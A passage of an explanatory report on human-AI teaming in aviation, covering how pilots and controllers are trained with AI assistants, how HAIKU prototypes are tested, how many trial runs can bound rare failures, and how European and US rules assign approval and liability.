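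Trainees may need to start without the assistant. Two controllers in Hurter's study warned that people who learn with AI too early could copy its methods before developing their own. They would then have no independent way to check it.

### Crew training with a non-human member

Crew resource management trains crews to share information, divide work and question each other. Some of its habits also work with software. For example, a pilot can announce "my speed" when taking a task back from an assistant, as with a colleague, provided the assistant confirms it.

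Other habits depend on the colleague being human. A captain who hears hesitation in a first officer's voice knows that something is wrong, but a synthetic voice usually sounds the same whether the advice is good or bad. Also, if the assistant's advice matches the captain's view, a first officer who disagrees may feel outvoted and keep quiet. Crews could practise giving their own views before anyone consults the assistant.

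*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, and its scope extends to staff competence. Project teams applied the list to three HAIKU prototypes, which tested whether it helped designers but not whether any particular training helps pilots or controllers.

| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Briefing users on the assistant's limits | Tested in *Beyond Recommendations*, where a warning did not stop pilots being misled |
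| Staging the assistant's errors in a simulator | A reasonable inference from how rare errors are in normal work; none of these studies tested it as training |
| Regular work without the assistant | Recommended by Procter and Rouncefield; the 14-hour rule predates AI agents |
| Learning the job before using AI | Advice from two controllers in Hurter's study |
| Crew resource management with an assistant | An extension of existing training; none of these studies tested it |
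| Starting with familiar advice, then moving towards better solutions | Proposed by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, but not tested |

The last measure would use conformance to win controllers over, then have the assistant teach them better methods. It is the riskiest, because controllers would learn to trust the assistant while it agreed with them and would need to examine its advice more closely once it began to disagree. An operator that tried this should tell controllers when the advice is about to change.

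Users may also need retraining for software updates, because a new version may correct the errors they have learned to expect and introduce others. Before it enters service, the operator could run the old training exercises on it, find the cases where its advice has changed, and have users practise those.

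## How is a human-AI team tested, and what can the tests prove?

An assessment starts with a written description of the task and the ways it could go wrong. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how HAIKU did this for ISA, the tower assistant that sequences runway traffic. A human factors specialist, the designer, an AI developer and a controller who had tried the prototype drew up a timeline of what the controller and ISA each do, then considered what could disrupt each step.

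In one failure case, the connection breaks and changes to ISA's order no longer reach the controller's screen. In another, aircraft from a flying school turn up unannounced and without electronic strips, so the controller has to create strips and fit them into the order. In a third, the order changes just as one controller takes over from another. The team concluded that the display must show whether the connection works, that ISA must place manually created strips in the order, and that the handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA. Each analysis took only one to five days and produced a list of failures to stage later in the simulator.

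### Checking the design against requirements

HAIKU's reviewers also put a long list of questions to each design team. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives the total as 165, although the counts it lists add up to 167:

| Area | Questions | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do licensed staff help to shape the design? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who is in charge, and who can switch tasks? |
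| Sense-making | 44 | Can the user see what the AI is responding to, and why? |
| Communication | 21 | Could the AI misunderstand speech? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Do non-AI displays let the user check the true state? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | What new skills do users need? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | How will the AI affect staffing and wellbeing? |

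Fifty-one of the questions also appear in EASA's guidance. Between December 2023 and January 2025, reviewers used the full set to assess FOCUS, COMBI and ISA, usually spending a full day with each team. They postponed most questions in the last two areas because the prototypes were too far from entering service.

One question is whether users can change the AI's settings to explore other solutions. Crews using COMBI can do this by changing the priority of their goals, but controllers using ISA and pilots using FOCUS cannot. The lack of this option is not always a fault, since a pilot using FOCUS in an emergency has no time to explore other solutions.

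Another question is whether the display makes clear that a problem has been resolved. ISA's team answered yes, because arrows on the strips mark a change in the order. But some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows, and controllers can veto a change only if they notice it.

The teams were also asked whether users can detect the AI's errors and step in. They answered yes, because participants had noticed problems, usually caused by faulty data. This is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many errors the participants missed. Researchers would need a complete list of the assistant's errors to work that out. Nobody had taught the participants how to recognise a malfunctioning assistant, either.

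The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues, including whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The questions evidently help find design problems early. But the design team helps answer them, so a "yes" is a prediction that still needs to be tested.

### Deciding what counts as success

HAIKU's validation framework sets out how to run those tests. According to CORDIS, the framework consists of success criteria, constructs, metrics, measurement methods, instruments and protocols. A construct is a quality that researchers cannot observe directly, such as trust. The project identified eight constructs and mapped its requirements onto them.

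For example, if the construct is situation awareness, the metric could be the share of questions about the traffic that a controller answers correctly. The method would be to pause the simulation to ask them, the instrument would be the list of questions, and the protocol would be the rules for when to pause. The success criterion might be that controllers with the assistant answer at least as many questions correctly as controllers without it.

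Researchers should choose their main measure before the trial. If an assistant makes no difference and they test it on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who choose their main measure afterwards can easily report that chance result as a benefit.

### What the measures can hide

| Measure | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
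|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness probes | Pause the simulation, hide the displays and ask about the situation | The questions teach participants what to watch, and people may not memorise what they can look up |
| Workload ratings | Ask participants how demanding the work was | A low rating may mean that the person has stopped checking |
| Response times | Time the person's reaction to an event or proposal | A fast response may be unthinking acceptance |
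| Separation losses | Count how often aircraft come too close | Losses are rare, and unsafe instructions often turn out well by luck |
| Eye tracking | Record where the person looks | Looking at a number is not the same as taking it in |

Researchers can resolve some of these ambiguities by combining measures. If controllers report less workload and respond faster, the assistant is probably helping as long as they still catch the errors that researchers stage, but catching fewer would suggest complacency. Expert judgement can also reveal problems that a count misses, as when Project Bluebird's assessor faulted an agent that had never lost separation.

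Software accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes an open simulator for assistants that combine radio messages, camera images and aircraft positions. In preliminary runs with runway conflicts, its example assistant took an average of 7.7 seconds to give its first warning. Speech recognition alone averaged 5.9 seconds. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in 7.7 seconds, so a warning based on a perfect transcript could still come too late.

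In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes evaluating whether the team is ready to work together, because many failures come from relying on AI when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. A trial should therefore count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

### Why many trials flatter the assistant

Realistic trials are expensive and take up pilots' and controllers' limited time, so most are small. HAIKU's first simulation of FOCUS had five pilots and its second had 12, the same number as COMBI's simulations. A trial this small can easily fail to reveal a serious weakness. If one pilot in five would miss a particular failure, there is still a 33% chance that all five pilots in a trial would catch it, and a 7% chance that all 12 would.

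People who volunteer to try an AI assistant may also like new technology more than their colleagues do, and those who know they are testing a prototype have a reason to check it. That is why HAIKU's pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat an approved product after a year of good advice.

In some trials a hidden person plays the part of the AI, as in the study of DiTA, the remote-tower assistant. Researchers can then quickly find out what controllers want before anyone writes the software. They cannot find out how controllers would cope with the software's mistakes, because a person makes different ones.

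A trial can also make an assistant look better than it is by leaving out a comparison with unaided pilots, as the MIT experiment did, or with a well-designed plain table.

The most serious gap is that few trials make the assistant fail, so most cannot show how people respond to its mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

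### Does the team beat its better member?

Most aviation trials test whether people do better with an assistant than without one. A harder test is whether the team also does better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (a measure called Hedges' g) so they could pool results from different tasks.

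On average, the teams did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
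| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement similar to management by consent. Their results suggest that a person's approval may add less, on average, as an assistant improves.

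#### What later studies found

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only ten studies included conditions with this feedback.

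When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the team did worse than its better member (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (+0.3), but the uncertainty range included zero. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The pattern is still a good reason to train participants properly before a trial.

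Studies of newer AI support the original finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this analysis was exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

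#### Does this apply to aviation?

The averages don't transfer directly to aviation. Many of the experiments had students or paid online workers make a series of independent decisions, whereas a controller's instruction changes the traffic the controller handles next. Pilots and controllers also have years of training, but they get less feedback than one might expect. For example, a crew that diverts to one airport never learns how a landing at another would have gone.

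A trial has to count dangerous errors separately, because an average score can also hide how many there are. Suppose an AI working alone makes 1,000 inefficient choices and ten dangerous ones in 100,000 decisions. When a controller approves each decision, the team makes 3,000 inefficient choices but only two dangerous ones. That is almost three times as many errors in total, but most passengers would prefer the team because fewer of its errors are dangerous.

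The meta-analyses show that when a human-AI team outperforms a person working alone, this does not prove that the person and the AI work well together. They also give designers a reason to test giving the person and the AI separate tasks, rather than assume that having a person check every AI proposal will help.

### A more convincing trial

A better trial would compare a person using the best conventional tool available, the AI alone, and the human-AI team in the same situations. For an assistant that only gives advice, "AI alone" means treating its first recommendation as the decision.

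| | Normal work | Emergency | AI wrong or unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a conventional tool | How good is the alternative? | How hard is the emergency? | How would the same situation go without the AI? |
| AI alone | What does the person add? | Does the AI cope with rare events? | How much harm would an uncorrected failure do? |
| Team | Does the assistant help? | Does it help when time is short? | Does the person notice and recover? |

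The last column needs at least two versions. In one, the assistant gives plausible but wrong advice. In the other, it stops working when the person is busy. A controller might handle the loss of the assistant well but still follow its bad advice, so doing well in one version is weak evidence of doing well in the other.

Participants should train with the assistant until they use it fluently, but nobody should tell them when it will fail. A failure surprises each person only once, because after that they look for the next one. Researchers can have the same people do normal work with and without the assistant, but they need separate groups for the surprise failure.

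Those groups have to be large. Suppose 20% of controllers miss a conflict when working with a conventional tool, and 40% miss it when the assistant does not flag it. A trial needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few projects could recruit 160 controllers on their own, but several countries could run the same scenarios and pool their results.

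### How many runs are enough?

Even a well-designed trial can prove little about rare failures. Suppose the team fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

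This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial has not shown that it is.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At half an hour each, 300,000 runs would take one simulator 17 years, running continuously. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 474,000. The runs also have to resemble real work and be independent. Five pilots flying six similar approaches each do not provide 30 independent tests, because each pilot's habits affect all six of their approaches.

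Researchers can use fewer human runs by testing the software and the controllers separately. If the software makes no dangerous errors in 30,000 automated runs, its error rate is probably below one in 10,000. If researchers then stage one dangerous error for each of 30 controllers and all 30 catch it, controllers probably miss fewer than one in ten. Multiplying these bounds gives an uncaught error rate below one in 100,000, with about 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold.

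This shortcut needs only 30 runs with people, so staged failures are the most valuable part of a trial. But the shortcut works only if the staged errors are as hard to catch as real ones and controllers are as alert after months of good advice as they were in the simulator. The automated runs also cannot reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out.

### From the simulator to service

Shadow operation tests the assistant on live traffic data, but the people handling the traffic do not see or use its output. At an airport with 500 landings a day, ISA could make 30,000 landing-time predictions in two months, and its developers could compare each with the actual time. Its proposed landing order would be harder to judge, because nobody would know how the traffic would have gone if controllers had followed it. A two-month test might also include no snow or summer storms.

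Shadow operation cannot show whether people become complacent, because nobody uses the advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests simulations lasting months rather than days to study how people's relationship with an assistant changes. A control centre could approximate this by bringing the same controllers back every few weeks and staging an error at an unpredictable point.

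Testing has to continue once the assistant is in use. The *Proposed Standard* from the US-based Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) envisages testing AI together with its users throughout the life of a system. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, monitoring is especially important in the first six to 12 months, and incident reporting systems are likely to need new categories for AI. An operator should look for problems before an accident happens, for example by counting wrong proposals that staff accepted, vetoes that came too late and occasions when the assistant stopped working.

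Software updates limit how much evidence can build up. If the airport with 500 landings a day receives a new version every six months, each version handles about 90,000 landings. Even if a version never failed, its record would show only that its failure rate is probably below one in 30,000 landings. To show that the rate is lower, the operator would have to update less often, pool records from several airports, or establish that results from the old version still apply to the new one.

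## Who authorises an assistant, and who answers when it is wrong?

Regulators decide when the evidence for an assistant is good enough to let it into service. Europe is still writing the rules that would set how much evidence developers must provide, and the FAA's main document on the subject is a work plan.

### European rules in December 2026

EASA's Concept Paper, the source of the levels from 1A to 3B, is guidance, not law. In Issue 2, EASA calls its content a first set of objectives and offers no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". The paper still matters in practice because EASA can refer to it in the documents that set the terms of a certification project. A developer who used a different approach would have to persuade EASA that it was just as safe.

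The proposed Issue 3 is draft guidance. EASA calls it the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap, so the next important documents will probably be rules.

EASA published the first draft of those rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications are general, and EASA says in Halldale's article that the most significant change is the framework's reach across all aviation sectors. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

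Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its replies six months later. EASA has promised a second proposal that will write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Until both proposals are in force, an assistant has to pass the ordinary approval process, and the Concept Paper is the best indication of what EASA will ask for.

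### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements do not directly bind the maker of a high-risk cockpit assistant, because Article 2(2), as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in products that aviation law already covers.

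The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach aviation through aviation law. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take those requirements "into account". The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, added this duty to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation. Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than applying it, so EASA has room to adapt the Act to aviation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, but the dates of EASA's own rules will matter more to aviation developers.

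Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency, such as a tool that finds hotel rooms for diverted passengers, does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. COMBI's maker could call it a planning aid, but it would probably qualify because it recommends airports on the basis of fuel and runway length, and a wrong recommendation could endanger the flight.

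#### Does the Act ban language models?

The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (EUROCONTROL, 2025) states that it currently rules them out because of hallucinations. The Act's definition of an AI system, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any technique that infers outputs from inputs. The Act prohibits certain uses, such as social scoring, rather than types of model, and it allows high-risk systems subject to conditions.

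Hallucinations would make it hard to meet the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, which apply in aviation only through aviation rules. The more immediate obstacle is that developers have no agreed way to get a language model approved. EASA includes language models in its roadmap but left them out of Issue 2 of its guidance. It can extend that guidance without waiting for politicians to change the Act.

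### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap creates no legal requirements either. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Frozen systems are much easier to approve, since the version in the aircraft is the one the FAA assessed. The roadmap also favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. An assistant installed in an airliner must still meet the same airworthiness rules as other equipment.

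In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Closer coordination could spare developers from preparing different evidence for each agency, but the agencies would still have to decide what evidence to require.

The FAA both runs and regulates most American air traffic control, so when it bought planning software for its Command Center, it was the customer and the overseer. European law separates running air traffic control from regulating it. An independent assessment would therefore be especially useful in the United States before software takes on more of a controller's work.

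### More harm, more evidence

EASA wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. Airliner certification already works on the first of these. Engineers ask what a failure could do, and the worse the answer, the rarer the failure has to be. Take two functions at opposite ends of the scale:

| | Suggesting a radio frequency | Landing the aircraft using a camera |
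|---|---|---|
| What a wrong output could do | The pilot calls the wrong controller and has to try again | The aircraft misses the runway and people die |
| Chance to catch it | The pilot can compare it with the last instruction | A few seconds at most |
| Usual limit for a failure this serious | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone | 3,000 | 3 billion |

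The last row uses the same 95% bound as the earlier calculation for simulator runs. One simulator would take more than 340,000 years to run for three billion hours. Testing alone can therefore support the radio function but not the landing function.

For conventional software, engineers close this gap by controlling how they develop it. They trace each part of the program to a written requirement and check it, with more rigour and independence as the possible harm increases. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to "find the runway", so EASA asks for "learning assurance" instead. The developer has to show how it selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions the system will meet, and how the trained model behaves when those conditions vary. For the landing function, that would mean evidence on wet runways, low sun, snow and worn markings. A backup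 system that locates the runway independently could also stop one wrong output from causing a crash.

#### Advice can be dangerous too

A system with little authority can still do great harm. In 1989, the crew of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth in England shut down the working engine instead of the damaged one, and 47 people died. An assistant that only named the failing engine would leave the decision to the pilots, but a wrong answer could lead them to make the same mistake. Its limited authority is therefore a poor reason to ask for little evidence that it is reliable.

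EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if staff fully and independently verify every output, but it does if they rely on it without that check. A pilot who glances at a recommendation and finds it plausible has not verified it independently. A developer should therefore not get credit for human checking unless trials show that people catch the errors.

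Stricter requirements for more autonomous systems also give developers a reason to choose a low classification. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), another EUROCONTROL paper, recommends unambiguous classes for this reason, and regulatory trials to test them in practice. A developer could exploit EASA's unclear boundary between 1B and 2A.

### Blamed either way

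Once an assistant is in service, a pilot can be blamed either for following its bad advice without checking it or for ignoring its good advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes this as a double bind. Letting users switch the assistant off adds another risk, because after an accident someone will ask whether it would have helped had it been on. That question could easily come up, since controllers told HAIKU's researchers that they would mainly use the tower assistant when busy.

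Controllers may be blamed more for wrongly rejecting an assistant's advice than for wrongly following it, because following an approved system looks easier to defend. This can distort their decisions. Suppose a controller believes there is a 70% chance that their own plan is the safe one and a 30% chance that the assistant's is. If the penalty for wrongly rejecting advice is three times the penalty for wrongly following it, the expected penalty is 0.9 for rejecting (0.3 × 3) and 0.7 for following (0.7 × 1). Requiring human approval would then protect nobody, because a controller who wanted to avoid punishment would follow advice they thought was probably wrong, raising the chance of an incident from 30% to 70%.

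Hindsight makes it easier to blame the crew. After the first 737 MAX crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. The need to change the design became generally accepted only after a second crash.

#### Who do the parties hold responsible?

Developers tend to place the decision with the user. According to Ryan, the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial says of its cockpit system FOR-DEC AI, "The pilot remains the decision-maker". The system organises information and compares options for the crew, and the company says crews can trace its reasoning. That would help pilots check it, but an assistant can still influence pilots who make the final decision, as the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover showed.

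Pilots' and controllers' associations focus more on whether the user has real control. The European Cockpit Association rejects any lower standard of control or understanding for systems that use AI. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, holds that automated systems must support controllers and that controllers' legal responsibilities when using them must be clear.

EASA's guidance is closer to the associations' position on this point than to the developers'. EASA warns regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. But its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators leaves them to ask applicants about responsibility under advanced automation.

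The associations have the better argument. An organisation should hold users responsible only for decisions they had the time, information and training to make. If an assistant allows ten seconds for a veto and the controller spends eight of them talking to a pilot, the organisation that chose the ten-second limit should answer for the result.

### Just culture

Aviation relies on people reporting their own mistakes, which they will not do if every report leads to punishment. The principle of "just culture" protects them. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety occurrences, defines it as a culture in which staff are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The regulation also limits employers' power to penalise staff for what they report, and requires organisations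 to adopt internal rules on just culture. These protections do not override national criminal law.

The reference to training is hard to apply to AI. It is unfair to punish a controller for missing an assistant's failure if they have never seen one before. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* cites an argument that responsibility therefore shifts towards the employer, which has to provide the training. Investigators would also need new skills to establish why the assistant gave its advice, and it may not be possible to recover the reason from a trained network.

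The AI Act gives little help on training. Before July 2026 it required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The article containing this requirement is also not among those that apply directly to high-risk aviation systems. Aviation's own training rules will therefore have to set the standard.

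Fear of blame could also make reports less useful. A controller might hesitate to write "I thought the advice might be right but preferred my own plan", even though designers need to know this.

#### What should the assistant record?

A good record can protect the user. It should include what the assistant displayed and when, which data and software version it used, and how the person responded. In the ten-second example, the log and the radio recording would show that the controller never had a fair chance to object. If the log recorded only "no veto", a reader could mistake the controller's silence for agreement.

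Body signals, such as those FOCUS and CODA use, are more sensitive because they can contradict the person's own account. In an early test of FOCUS, one pilot did not believe the pulsing light had helped, although the pilot's readings settled faster with it. In an investigation, a lawyer could use a similar contradiction to suggest that a pilot who remembered being calm was lying or had panicked.

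Startle detectors are still too unreliable for that. A high heart rate also doesn't show that someone made a bad decision.

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A startle detector that helps a pilot recover has an obvious safety purpose, but an airline that used the same readings to judge which pilots were confident enough for promotion could not claim one. European law also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations, although judicial authorities can permit disclosure. Operators should treat body signals at least as strictly, by deleting them after a short period unless there is an accident and keeping them away from managers who assess staff.

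### Who pays?

Passengers have the clearest claim. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention requires the airline to compensate passengers for death or injury up to a set limit, even if it was not at fault. Above that limit, the airline can avoid paying if it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party, such as the maker of an assistant, was solely to blame.

A claim against the maker is more difficult. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and its rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. But a claimant still has to establish what makes a trained system defective. If ordinary software deploys the wrong flap setting because of a programming error, it has failed to meet its specification. But if a maker promised an assistant that was right 999 times in 1,000 and delivered exactly that, a wrong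 answer that contributed to a crash was within the specification. A court could still find that the specification was unsafe, that the maker gave too little warning, or that the airline should not have used the assistant for that task.

Regulatory approval would not necessarily settle who answers for an assistant's mistakes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* predicts that developers may treat certification as proof that any remaining fault lies with the user, and opposes legal exemptions for them. It is right to oppose these exemptions, because developers know most about the system's weaknesses and can do most to correct them.

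Employers can be liable for how they organise the work. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company Skyguide over the Überlingen collision and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The company had tolerated leaving one controller alone at night. An air traffic service that replaced a second controller with an assistant would face similar questions about whether one person could cope when the assistant failed.

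The legal position of individual pilots and controllers remains the least certain, because national criminal laws differ and courts have little experience of professionals whose judgement an AI system influenced. An airline and a manufacturer can agree by contract how to share the cost of a claim, but a contract cannot protect a pilot from prosecution.

### Will staff leave safety to the machine?

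Legal responsibility is only one reason people take care. Many pilots and controllers see safety as the core of their job, and an assistant that appears to handle safety for them could weaken that belief. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, three experts considered how AI might change the answers to a 48-question safety culture survey on topics such as management's commitment, reporting, and how staff handle risk, and they identified both possible harms and possible benefits.

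The concern is that AI could make staff feel less competent and in control, and those feelings are partly why people look after safety. AI could do this by making roles unclear, making jobs less secure or restricting what staff may do. According to the paper, the risk is likely to be greatest from level 2B upwards, where the AI can act on its own initiative. This theory is reasonable, but it is based on expert judgement rather than observation of a changing workforce.

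HAIKU's early trials of the startle and tower assistants gave no sign of such a decline, but a few simulator sessions cannot show whether someone will care less about safety after five years. Another HAIKU project offers a better reason for optimism. Researchers hoped that machine learning would find patterns in an airport's incident data, but there were too few incidents. When they showed the data to operational staff at a meeting, the group soon found a pattern, so the tool ended up giving staff a larger part in safety work.

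Airlines and air traffic services could test the concern. EUROCONTROL's survey has been in use since 2005, and 33 European states have applied it, most more than once. A control centre could run it before introducing an assistant and every year after, and compare the results with those of a similar centre that has no assistant. It should also compare the number of incidents that staff report with the number that radar and other systems record. If recorded incidents stayed level while reports fell, staff might be losing interest in safety, or they might be afraid of what the assistant's log would show.
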